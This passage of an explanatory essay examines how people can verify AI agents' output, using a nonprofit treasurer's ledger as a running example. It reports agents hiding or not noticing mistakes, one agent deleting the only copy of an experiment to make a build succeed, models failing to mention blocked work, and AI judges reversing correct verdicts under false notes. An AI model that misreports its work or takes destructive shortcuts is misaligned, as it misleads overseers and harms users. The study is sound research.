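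The direct evidence is limited. Felder and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people accept AI answers whether or not they were correct, while sources could help people rely on correct answers. In the Magentic-UI comparison, participants recognised about half of the wrong answers that came with citations. One complained that citations steer the reader to the agent's sources, when other sources might disagree. A citation to a real clause also can't show that a later amendment replaced the clause, as with the property deed in GDP.pdf. Some people take the mere presence of evidence as proof. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had evidence for every criterion they could think of.

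Marked changes show where the new file differs from the original. They work best when the reviewer knows how many differences to expect. If the treasurer asks the system to correct a supplier's name in three places and the comparison shows four changes, she knows to look at that file more closely. If the system converts 400 amounts, all 400 will be marked, and the €397.50 will look no more suspicious than the others.

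A broad rewrite creates the same difficulty in prose. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested this with four AI models as reviewers. The models approved the same change in meaning more often when it was part of a wider rewrite than when it appeared alone, by 23 to 60 percentage points. One model rejected a change from "often" to "always" when it was the only edit, but approved it within a rewrite and called the shift minor. People may behave differently, but they would also have to find the change among the other edits. A lawyer who wants one clause changed has good reason to ask for the smallest possible edit and to refuse a general polish at the same time.

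*What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) suggests that, for critical revisions, the system should list every proposed change and apply only those the user approves. This would protect the original until the user decides, but if the list is long, the user could click through it rapidly, as happens with other approval requests.

### Which aid for which error?

Each aid shows a different part of the work, so the best choice depends on where the error is likely to be.

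| Aid | Cost to the person | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can easily hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of finished work | One review, about four minutes per web question in the final Magentic-UI study | Missing steps, guesses, poor sources | Details that the trace leaves out or gets wrong |
| Pauses during the work | An interruption at each important step | Wrong formulas and choices, before later steps use them | One wrong value among many in the same step |
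| Plan approval | One or more early interruptions, 8–18 minutes for a software feature | Misread instructions, bad assumptions, missing steps | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| Citations | One lookup per claim | Invented or misquoted sources | Relevant passages that the system never cites |
| Marked changes | One review, longer for every change | Changes nobody asked for | Wrong values among the changes someone did ask for |

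Sabouri and colleagues' case for involving users during the task is strong when early choices affect all the later steps and only the user knows what she wants. The aquarium agent could have asked where the family lived, and then nobody would have had to find its assumption in a long trace. But answering ten such questions may take the user as much effort as doing the job herself. A short plan that lists the assumptions would probably provide most of the same benefit with one interruption, although none of these studies has compared the two approaches directly.

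People still need to review the result in either case, because agents make mistakes in carrying out good plans and people approve bad steps. The treasurer could settle the exchange rate and the category rules beforehand, then compare the finished ledger with the original to look for missing entries and altered names. Finding the swapped digits requires recalculation, which works best when it runs automatically after each edit. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), none of the planted errors remained in 24 AI-written papers after automatic checks of this kind.

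## Can software, a second model or the system's own report do the checking?

A short program can recalculate 400 amounts in well under a second, and its mistakes are largely unrelated to a language model's. A second model can judge things a short program can't, such as the meaning of a contract clause, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. The easiest option is to read the system's report on its own work, but the system that wrote the report also made any mistakes in the work.

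### Three small checks on the ledger

Suppose the treasurer runs three checks whenever the system returns her converted ledger. The first counts the entries. The second multiplies the old total by 0.92 and compares the result with the new total. The third goes through both files entry by entry, comparing names and dates and recalculating each amount.

| Error | Count | Total | Entry by entry |
|---|---|---|---|
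| €397.50 instead of €379.50 | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| One entry missing | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| One entry missing, another copied twice | Misses it | Catches it, unless the amounts are equal | Catches it |
| Two volunteers' names swapped | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Pizza receipt under staff costs instead of events | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
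| Wrong exchange rate in both the request and the check | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The total can also help her locate an error. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, so a difference of €18 suggests swapped digits. But rounding 400 amounts to the nearest cent usually moves the total by a few cents and can move it by up to €2, so she could mistake a five-cent error for rounding. The entry-by-entry comparison would still find it.

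None of the checks helps with the last two rows. The original ledger doesn't settle whether pizza is an event cost, and a program won't catch a wrong rate in the ledger if it uses the same rate.

All three checks also depend on a rule that applies to every entry, and the one-page board summary has none because each number in it comes from a different calculation.

### A recipe for every number

*PaperAnchor* describes a tool of the same name that handles this problem in research papers written by AI agents. The agent has to supply the calculation along with the number:

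1. The agent types a number and puts an invisible tag after it.
2. Under the same tag, it writes a recipe, which is a few lines of Python that compute the value from the raw data, plus one line describing what the value is.
3. After every edit, a program reruns the recipes and compares the results with the printed numbers.
4. If a number doesn't match, the program sends the agent the recipe's value. The agent should first make sure the recipe computes what the sentence claims, and then correct the number, never the recipe.

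A number with *d* decimals passes if

|r − v| ≤ ½ × 10<sup>−d</sup>

where r is the recipe's unrounded result and v is the printed number. In one recorded session, the researchers had changed a result from 0.75 to 0.80. The recipe returned 0.749682, which is about 0.05 away when the rule allows 0.005, and the agent restored the correct figure.

Further rules stop the agent from passing the test by copying its own number. The recipe has to read data files that existed before the session and haven't changed since. It can't contain the printed number or do any rounding. Written notes don't count as data, because they may be out of date.

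Searching the data for the printed number works badly, though it is simpler than recalculating it. In a sample of agent-written numbers, the search caught 1 of 13 errors, and recalculation caught 12. Many correct numbers are new calculations that appear nowhere in the files, and large collections of data contain a match for almost anything. When the researchers altered every decimal number in ten papers, 91% of the altered values still matched something in the files, compared with 95% of the real ones.

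### The same check in different places

The researchers then tested when the check should run. They planted 138 errors in 24 draft papers. Ninety-six of the errors made the paper's own method look better, and the rest were slips in the last digit. The model Claude Sonnet 5.5 revised each draft in response to an AI-written review, under five versions of the check and two comparison conditions.

| Condition | Planted errors left, of 138 | Turns per paper |
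|---|---|---|
| No check | 74 | 7.1 |
| Random refusals of edits, without a check | 65 | 16.5 |
| Check offered as a tool | 71 | 6.6 |
| Audit by a larger model at the end | 3 | 14.0, plus 18.6 for the auditor |
| Automatic feedback after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic refusal of edits that fail | 0 | 19.9 |
| Numbers filled in from the recipes | 0 | 7.8 |

(A turn is one round of work by the agent. The counts of remaining errors follow from the published averages.)

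Offering this writer an optional check made almost no difference, although the check used the same code and rules as the automatic versions. Refusing faulty edits worked no better than reporting them and took more than twice as many turns. In a further test, the agent received a note from the "lead author" with an instruction not to weaken the paper's headline results. With automatic feedback, the agent still corrected all 96 flattering errors.

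Two other models did better than Sonnet when they had the check as a tool. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 left 20 of the 138 errors, and the larger Opus 5.5 left none of the 46 in its eight papers. Both took five to six times as many turns as Sonnet. The researchers didn't run these two models without a check, so the models may have used the tool or may simply have worked more carefully. With automatic feedback, none of the three models left any planted errors.

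As a side effect of the automatic versions, writers who had to supply recipes added 10 to 13 new numbers per paper, compared with 31 for writers who didn't have to. Fewer new numbers could be an advantage in a board summary, but less of one if the board needs the missing figures.

### When the recipe answers a different question

The perfect scores come from a favourable test, because every planted error was in a number that already had a working recipe. For a harder test, the researchers sampled 300 numbers that agents had added or changed in earlier drafts. People recalculated 122 by hand and found 16 errors, and the recipes exposed 14 of these.

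In the other two cases, the recipe correctly computed a slightly different quantity. One paper reported 14 data series, and its recipe counted 14, but two of them were variants of others, so the right answer was 12. The program can't check whether a recipe matches the meaning of the sentence. If the treasurer's board summary gives a total for "events" and the recipe includes event insurance, the number passes even if the board wouldn't count insurance.

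Recalculation also raised false alarms on 24 of 193 numbers that two AI auditors had judged correct. By the same standard, it raised twice as many false alarms as it caught errors. Many of these alarms pointed to a poor recipe, which an agent could rewrite.

Checks can also break without anyone noticing. In early runs, PaperAnchor sometimes did nothing, either because it ran out of time or because the agent had edited the file by a route the tool didn't cover, and the result looked the same as a pass. A treasurer who relies on an automatic check could occasionally change one amount on purpose to see whether she still gets a warning.

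### What to ask a second model

A second model can read the sentence along with the number, so in principle it could flag the 14 series. How many problems it finds depends heavily on what people ask it for.

An overall score is a poor way to check a document. In PaperAnchor, three Claude models reviewed 60 real papers, with and without five wrong numbers in the text. The wrong numbers lowered the average score by 1.6 to 3.3 points out of 100, while two reviews of the same unaltered paper differed by 2.0 to 4.8 points. Removing the experiments section and every table hardly changed the smallest model's scores.

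More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, and the researchers conclude that the reviewers saw the errors. That may be too generous, because the researchers also counted quotations in the review's summary, where a reviewer can repeat a wrong number without questioning it.

In a pilot, a model given the clean and altered versions of a paper together preferred the clean one in 88–94% of comparisons. The treasurer can likewise give the second model her original ledger along with the new one and ask for the differences, since a general opinion of the new one would be of little use.

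Specific questions also helped. When the researchers gave Sonnet the data and asked it to list wrong numbers, it found 4 of the 16 errors. When they asked for the probability that each number was wrong, Sonnet found 9 and Opus found 12. However, they chose the cutoffs for flagging a number after seeing the results, and those cutoffs were very low (4% and 6%), so a new user wouldn't know where to set them.

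GPT 5.4's general ratings were also a poor substitute for the parsers in DELEGATE-52. Laban and colleagues found that on the harder cases the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47, only slightly better than the roughly 0.40 for simple measures of shared wording, which cost nothing to run.

### A judge that was right about older models

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a more ambitious AI judge. It assessed freelance projects, such as floor plans and animated advertisements, by opening the AI's work and a professional's work in real applications. Its developers adjusted it on four older AI systems until it accepted about 3% of their projects, as human evaluators had. Then they applied it to two newer models:

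| | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

People had rejected about two thirds of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge passed, even assuming it passed every project they accepted. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still be useful for comparing them.

One project shows how such a judge can go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that didn't match it. To find the mismatch, the judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and current agents are bad at operating that kind of software. A judge therefore tends to be weak at the same tasks as the AI worker.

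A second agent can still help as a critic. The Center for AI Safety had one review each project and send it back for revision, and found that this improved the results, but didn't publish by how much. A critic is useful even if it finds only some of the problems, but it would have to find nearly all of them before the treasurer could rely on it to decide when to stop checking.

### One sentence can change the verdict

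AI judges can also be swayed by what other people think of the work. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four models that judged whether an agent had completed a task. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judged a task three times without a note and three times after reading one that claimed a domain expert had already reviewed the work. The note, which could be true or false, contradicted the judge's usual verdict.

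False notes overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, then failed the agent because the "expert" had failed it. In 67–75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge likewise reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

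The treasurer could cause this herself by writing "I've been through the amounts and they're fine" when she asks for a second check. Such a note may do less harm than a false complaint, because on four of the five sets of tasks, notes claiming failure overturned correct verdicts more often than notes claiming success did.

The best remedy was an added instruction telling the judge not to rely on earlier reviews. For one of the Claude judges, it cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5% of correct verdicts, and it also cut helpful reversals, where the note corrected a mistaken judge, from 30% to 12% of wrong verdicts. Brown and colleagues see the loss of helpful reversals as a serious drawback, but whether it matters depends on how often the judge is right on its own. If the judge alone is right in 80 cases out of 100 and always receives a note that contradicts it, the instruction saves about 10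 correct verdicts (80 × 13%) and loses about 4 corrections (20 × 18%). The instruction does more harm than good only if the judge alone is right less than 58% of the time.

The first system's explanations can mislead a checker in the same way. In an early audit for the PaperAnchor study, the AI auditors could read the writers' recipes. When the audit was repeated without the recipes, the auditors disagreed with 17 of the 40 errors reported the first time. In about ten of those 17, the first auditor had followed a recipe that computed the wrong quantity. It is probably safer to give a second model the source files and the finished document without the first model's explanation of its work.

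### Why two models may not be twice as good

Suppose 50 of 1,000 ledgers contain an error and each model misses 40% of those 50. If models miss errors independently, two models in a row leave 50 × 0.4<sup>2</sup> = 8 wrong ledgers undetected, and each extra model cuts the remaining number by 60%.

Now suppose that a tenth of the errors fool every model, perhaps because they all overlook the same kind of footnote. Each model still misses 40% overall, so it must miss a third of the remaining errors (0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.4). With *n* models, the number of wrong ledgers that get through is

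50 × (0.1 + 0.9 × (⅓)<sup>n</sup>).

| Number of models checking | Wrong ledgers left, if misses are independent | Wrong ledgers left, if a tenth of errors fool every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.2 |

Five models that share blind spots miss ten times as many errors as five independent models would, and adding more models never brings the number missed below five. Adding models also increases false alarms. If each model independently rejects 10% of correct ledgers and one rejection is enough to send a ledger back, five models send back 41% of the correct ones.

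The PaperAnchor study gives a rough idea of how often models miss the same errors. Two Claude models audited the 300 numbers separately. Of the 16 errors that people found, both models caught 10, only one caught 4, and both missed 2. Each model missed four on average, so if their misses were independent, we would expect them to share at most one. One extra shared miss is weak evidence of overlap, and models from different companies might overlap less. But in Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions, 15 of 18 models failed on the same variant of one question, so many models clearly share some weaknesses.

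After two auditors have checked the work, a different kind of check is more useful than a third auditor. Recalculation caught both errors that the two auditors had missed. In a separate comparison, an Opus auditor caught the two errors that recalculation had missed. Together, recalculation and the Opus auditor found all 16 errors but also raised 31 false alarms.

### What agents notice about their own mistakes

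Many agents finish with a message about what they did. It can list a problem only if the agent noticed one.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. In 38.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent never acknowledged it. When an agent did acknowledge a mistake, an error message had usually alerted it. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so a user who read only the end would have seen no sign of failure.

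AI models judged whether the agents had noticed their mistakes, and Rahman and colleagues describe this part of their results as directional. The tasks also differ from document work, where error messages are probably rarer. A program often crashes if the agent misspells a name, but a misspelled name in a ledger doesn't trigger an error message.

Outside feedback seems to make up for some of this. On the software tasks, the agents overlooked 76% of first mistakes in their own reasoning but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests revealed the problem. On the terminal tasks, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. But the pattern fits the PaperAnchor results, where agents corrected nearly every error that a program flagged.

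Giving the full record of a run to another model is only a partial solution. The best of six models identified the first mistake in 27% of the faulty software runs and 32% of the faulty terminal runs. The models were better at deciding whether a run contained any mistake, but their results varied widely. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty runs, though about two in five of its alarms were false, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the job located mistakes better than the large ones. Using it to choose between several attempts at each terminal task raised the success rate from 82% to 90%.

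A true report can also leave out the worst part. One agent ran out of disk space while building software, so it deleted a large folder that held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The software then built correctly, and the benchmark counted the task as solved.

### Obstacles that go unmentioned

Sometimes an agent runs into a problem and doesn't report it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models, released in November 2026, did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception".

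For the treasurer, the missing file might be October's receipts. If the system fills the gap with estimates and returns a complete ledger, counting the entries won't reveal the problem, and she can catch it by comparing the ledger with the receipts only if she has them.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. The treasurer could likewise ask for a list of every file the system couldn't open and every amount it had to estimate. Her version may work less well, because OpenAI tested its own instructions in its own product. It also can't help with the €397.50, because the system can't list a digit swap it didn't detect.

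### Do people check less once software has checked?

Fahn and Li, in an essay on the University of Hong Kong's website, argue that automatic checking can undermine human checking, because people who believe the system has already checked the work have less to gain from checking it carefully themselves. Fahn and Li say that evidence from algorithm-assisted evaluation supports this, but they don't name a study.

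The experiments described earlier make the claim plausible, but none of them compared people who reviewed the same document with and without an automatic check. Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked faster with the more accurate AI, but that AI gave advice rather than checking finished work. The green ticks in the last Magentic-UI study may have made people too confident, but the display differed in other ways too. Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers usually did further checks on code that had to pass automatic ones, but no group worked without the automatic checks.

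Checking less can also be the right response. In Lijo's model, when software halves the error rate from 2% to 1%, the best checking time falls from 4.3 to 0.8 minutes per ledger. That calculation assumes the remaining errors are as easy to find as the old ones, which is doubtful if the software has removed all the wrong amounts and left the wrong categories.

Suppose again that 50 ledgers in 1,000 are wrong and that the treasurer catches 60% of each kind of error, so 20 get through. She then installs a program that catches every wrong amount and nothing else.

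| | 30 of the 50 errors are wrong amounts | 10 of the 50 errors are wrong amounts |
|---|---|---|
| She checks everything herself, without the program | 20 get through | 20 get through |
| She uses the program and still checks the rest | 8 get through | 16 get through |
| She uses the program and stops checking | 20 get through | 40 get through |

If the errors are equally serious, she is worse off only when the program catches a smaller share of them than she used to catch. If she stopped checking altogether, she would lose nothing in the first column, but twice as many errors would reach the board in the second. A message saying only "checks passed" would look the same in both cases, so the program should also list what it didn't check, starting with the categories.

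## How much checking does a task need?

A treasurer who knows which errors her software leaves behind still has to decide how long to spend looking for them. A run of 20 correct ledgers is weaker evidence than it seems that the next one will be correct, but most people would rely on that experience and check the next one less closely.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose each ledger has the same chance *q* of being wrong, independently of the others, and the treasurer's checks find every error. The chance that *n* ledgers in a row are clean is (1 − *q*)<sup>n</sup>. A high error rate makes a long clean run unlikely, so she can rule out any rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate she can't rule out is the one at which

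(1 − *q*)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so

*q* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 20 clean ledgers, the exact limit is 14%, or about one ledger in seven. After 300 it is 1%, but at one a month, 300 ledgers take 25 years. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

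The treasurer doesn't find every error, though. If she finds only a share *s* of them, the chance that a ledger looks wrong to her is *s* × *q*, so she has to divide the limit by *s*. With a catch rate of 40%, close to the programmers' rate for silent defects, the limit is about 2.5% after 300 clean checks and 35% after 20. She can't learn anything from a clean record about kinds of error she never finds.

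The 95% limit is the worst error rate still reasonably compatible with the record, and the true rate is probably lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using the limit in further calculations as a precaution can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the treasurer's old system gets 5% of ledgers wrong and a new one has produced 20 clean ledgers. If she took the limit of 14% as the new system's error rate, she would keep the old system, although the new one is probably better. The article recommends combining the record with prior knowledge. If other people's tests suggest that one ledger in 20 is wrong, and she gives those tests as much weight as 20 ledgers of her own, her 20 clean ledgers lower her estimate to one in 40, or 2.5%.

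This greatly affects when she can stop checking. In Lijo's example, described earlier, checking is no longer worthwhile once the error rate is below about 0.85%. Lijo uses the 95% limit and so requires 352 thorough audits without an error. With the combined estimate, the treasurer would reach that threshold after about 100. She has a reason to continue beyond that, because she wouldn't notice the system getting worse if she stopped checking.

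### When the record stops applying

The rule of three assumes that the next ledger is like the earlier ones. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on six kinds of financial document work and found that they often weren't interchangeable. One open-weight model got 92.7% of all items right, four points below the best model. But on reconciliation, checking whether a closing balance follows from the opening balance and a list of transactions, it got 31.9% right, while the best model got 98.6%. If a treasurer switched between them because their overall scores were close, her record with earlier ledgers would lose most of its value as evidence about reconciliation.

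The type of task matters just as much. Across Ahuja's four models, accuracy was 100% for copying fixed details out of fund documents and 80% for reconciliation. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a system that extracts information on patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but this ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category.

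Document length and instructions can also change the error rate, as they did in DELEGATE-52, so a model's record on short ledgers is weak evidence of how accurately it will handle a long one.

A record that mixes different tasks can also make the evidence for one of them look stronger than it is. If 290 of the treasurer's 300 clean results were files sorted by date and 10 were currency conversions, the upper limit on the error rate for conversions is 26%, not 1%. When something changes, she can still use the old results as background knowledge, but she should start a new count.

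### How people learn from errors

The best recent evidence on how people respond to an AI system's track record comes from Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They preregistered their experiment, publishing their hypotheses in advance, and ran it with 577 US adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

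Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, participants do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, so the bids measure reliance with real money.

| Errors seen in ten tasks | Average bid | Success rate seen × 50 cents |
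|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More errors led to lower bids, as the researchers had predicted. But bids fell by only 6 cents between one error and five, while the tool's apparent value (the last column, which is not from the paper) fell by 20 cents. People seem to have underreacted to the number of errors, though there are other explanations. For example, they had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their skill may have lowered their bids and blurred the differences.

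Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on easy tasks to reduce trust more than errors on hard tasks, because people find them surprising. Average bids were 23 cents after easy-task errors and 25 cents after hard-task errors, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). An exploratory analysis found a clear difference among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, but only when they had seen five errors. In a questionnaire, easy-task errors lowered people's stated expectations of AI more than hard-task errors did, so the surprise may affect beliefs without changing how much people bid.

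The treasurer's situation is harder in two ways. Participants in the experiment were told how many errors there had been, but she knows only about the errors she finds. And none of them saw a perfect record, so the experiment doesn't show how far people trust a system after 20 clean results.

It is safer for a reviewer to overestimate the error rate than to underestimate it. In Lijo's example, suppose 10% of drafts are wrong. A reviewer who believes the rate is 1% loses an average of 33.5 minutes per draft, including the time people later spend on the errors she missed. A reviewer who believes every draft is wrong loses an average of 7 minutes.

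### When a check pays

A check is worth doing if

chance of an error × chance of finding it × loss avoided > cost of the check.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, derive a version of this rule from a model of a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it, or delegate it and check. In their version, checking avoids less than the full damage from an error, because a worker who finds one still has to redo the work and may get it wrong again.

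Suppose the treasurer values her time at €30 an hour and considers three parts of the ledger job. All the figures are invented.

| Part and check | Chance of an error | Chance of finding it | Loss avoided | Value of the check | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expense categories for an internal overview, read one by one | 30% | 50% | €10 | €1.50 | €10 |
| Converted amounts, compared by total | 5% | 90% | €40 | €1.80 | €0.50 |
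| Claim to a funder, compared with the receipts | 2% | 60% | €5,000 | €60 | €15 |

The categories are the least worth checking, even though they are the most likely to be wrong. The claim is worth half an hour of checking even though 98% of claims are right, and would be until the error rate fell below 0.5%. A non-profit that files two claims a year will never have a long enough record to establish that the rate is that low.

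A colleague should also check the claim if the second check would save more than it costs. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison, weighing the extra cost of a stronger check against the extra loss it prevents. After the treasurer's check, 0.8% of claims are still wrong. If the colleague finds half of those errors, the second check saves €20 on average and costs €15. A third person with the same catch rate would save only €10 more, so two checks are enough. If the colleague tends to overlook the same things as the treasurer, even the second check may cost more than it saves.

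A check's value also depends on when it happens. In that paper's model, a check catches only errors from earlier steps, so even a perfect check helps little if most errors arise later. The treasurer could verify every amount in the ledger and still send a wrong claim if the system then copied one into the wrong box.

### When it is cheaper to do the work by hand

Ahuja argues that a tool is worth using even with full review if checking takes much less time than producing the work, but not if checking takes nearly as long as deciding. The funder's claim is close to the second case. Suppose the treasurer takes 40 minutes to do a claim by hand and gets 0.5% of them wrong.

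| | By hand | Delegated, with both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work or writing instructions | €20 | €2.50 |
| Checking | – | €30 |
| Expected loss from remaining errors | €25 | €20 |
| Total | €45 | €52.50 |

Delegation produces slightly fewer wrong claims, but she should still do this task herself unless it would take her more than 55 minutes. If she delegated it and checked nothing, the total would be €102.50.

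The answer depends on how good she is at checking. If she found 80% of errors instead of 60%, the colleague's check would no longer be worthwhile, and delegation would cost only €37.50. Such sudden switches are typical in Huang and colleagues' model, where the benefit of delegating is proportional to the share of work delegated. It is therefore nearly always best to delegate everything or nothing, and a small difference in someone's ability to find errors can change which is better. They conclude that access to AI helps people who are good at checking and can lower the quality of other people's work, even if everyone behaves rationally. This result is theoretical, and they illustrate it with data but do not test it on workers.

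Sometimes correcting an error is the only part of a task that is easier to do by hand. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents on everyday tasks. In two trials with invoices and a spreadsheet, participants downloaded the file and corrected a minor error themselves instead of asking the agent to do it again.

### Checks in the middle of a long job

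Zhou and colleagues also studied when to check. If people check only at the end and find a mistake, they have to search back through the steps for its source, then wait while the agent redoes everything after it. Checking every step takes time even when the steps are correct. The researchers' model calculates the expected total time for each possible checking schedule and selects the shortest.

In one example, an agent has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and each confirmation, inspection and repeated step takes the same time. Once the user has verified the first step, the best schedule is to check after the second, third and fifth steps. In an experiment with 48 people, schedules from the model reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them.

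The tasks were a shopping cart, image editing and a cooking game, with simulated agents. The model also assumes that a person who looks at a wrong result will recognise it, so once a result passes a check, all the earlier steps are treated as correct. That assumption is optimistic for swapped digits in a ledger. If the treasurer misses them at the first checkpoint, the schedule gives her no reason to look at that step again.

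### Checking a sample

The treasurer can check 20 entries chosen at random instead of reading all 400. If 40 entries are wrong, she has about an 88% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one is wrong, her chance of picking it is 5%, and she would have to check 380 entries to raise that to 95%. Random sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a system often gets categories wrong, but it is unlikely to find one misdirected payment unless she checks most of the entries.

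Sampling is just as unreliable for estimating the damage from a rare error. Auditors scale up the errors they find in a sample to estimate the total. The US standard on audit sampling, PCAOB's *AS 2315* (PCAOB oversees the auditors of public companies), gives the example of $3,000 in overstatements among 50 of 1,000 items, which projects to $60,000 for the whole account. This works if the errors are numerous and small. But suppose the treasurer's ledger contains only one error, of €4,000. Nineteen in 20 of her samples would miss it and project no loss, and the other would project a loss of €80,000.

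Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors should therefore examine every item that would be too risky to leave out, such as one large enough to distort the accounts by itself, and sample from the rest. The treasurer could check the 12 largest payments and any change to bank details, then sample 20 of the remaining entries. She should pick the large payments from the original ledger, because the system may have turned a €5,000 grant into €50.

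To find missing entries, the treasurer also has to pick entries from the old ledger and look for them in the new one. According to the standard, auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. If she picks entries from the new ledger and traces them back, every one will have a source, however many others the system dropped. Even checking all 400 entries won't help her catch errors that she sees but doesn't recognise.

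She can also concentrate on the kinds of entry that tend to go wrong. In the study of clinical notes, an auditing procedure that sampled more from the categories where it found errors needed fewer samples to show that the system fell short of a set standard. Similarly, the treasurer could check more category decisions after finding a wrong one. But she shouldn't treat the share of errors in such a sample as the error rate for the whole ledger, because she chose entries that were more likely to be wrong.

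Another option is to have the system rate its confidence in each item. When Ahuja's tools gave no confidence ratings, reviewers had no basis for skipping anything. With sources and confidence ratings, reviewers would have had to check an estimated 49% of the items to keep errors in the final output to 1%. On new cases, errors stayed within that limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. When the tools summarised real company filings, their confidence ratings were almost useless for telling right statements from wrong ones, so the treasurer would need to test the ratings on her own documents before relying on them.

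### Accepting or rejecting a whole file

Factories use acceptance sampling, which means testing a sample from a batch to decide whether to accept the whole batch. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards institute NIST, the US military first used it on bullets in the Second World War. Testing used up the bullets, so the military couldn't test them all, but testing none could have been disastrous in battle.

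In the simplest plans, an inspector checks *n* items and rejects the batch if more than *c* are defective. If the treasurer checks 50 of her 400 entries and recognises every error she looks at, her chance of accepting the ledger is:

| Wrong entries in the ledger | She tolerates no errors in the sample | She tolerates one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 100% |
| 4 | 58% | 92% |
| 20 | 6% | 26% |
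| 40 | 0.4% | 3% |

NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes the two risks she must balance. Producer's risk is the chance of rejecting an acceptable batch, and consumer's risk is the chance of accepting an unacceptable one. If she considers four wrong entries tolerable and 20 unacceptable, the strict plan has a producer's risk of 42% and a consumer's risk of 6%, while the lenient plan has risks of 8% and 26%. Neither plan protects her against a single severe error, and the lenient plan always accepts a ledger with only one wrong entry.

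She does have an advantage over the military, because checking an entry doesn't destroy it. If the sample fails, she can go through the whole ledger or send it back.

Some plans cover only a fraction of the batches. The treasurer could check every ledger from a new system, move to every third one after a long run without errors, and return to checking them all when she finds an error or the model changes. This saves time on routine work, but she would miss a severe error in a ledger she skips, so she would still check the large payments every month.

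### Planted errors

Each of these calculations needs the treasurer's catch rate. A colleague could measure it by changing 20 entries in copies of several ledgers and counting how many the treasurer finds. If she finds 8, her catch rate is 40%, though with only 20 changed entries the true figure could be anywhere from 19% to 64%. The limit after 300 clean checks would then be between 1.6% and 5.2%.

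The same test gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If she finds 40% of the planted errors and four real ones, there were probably about ten real errors, so about six remain. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. The colleague also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all afterwards.

Airport software routinely inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags, which gives screeners regular feedback and shows them threats more often. At many airports, screeners who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the inserted threats. But 51 screeners who rated a sample of the images judged that 34%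 had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may therefore catch fewer than 88% of real, well-hidden threats.

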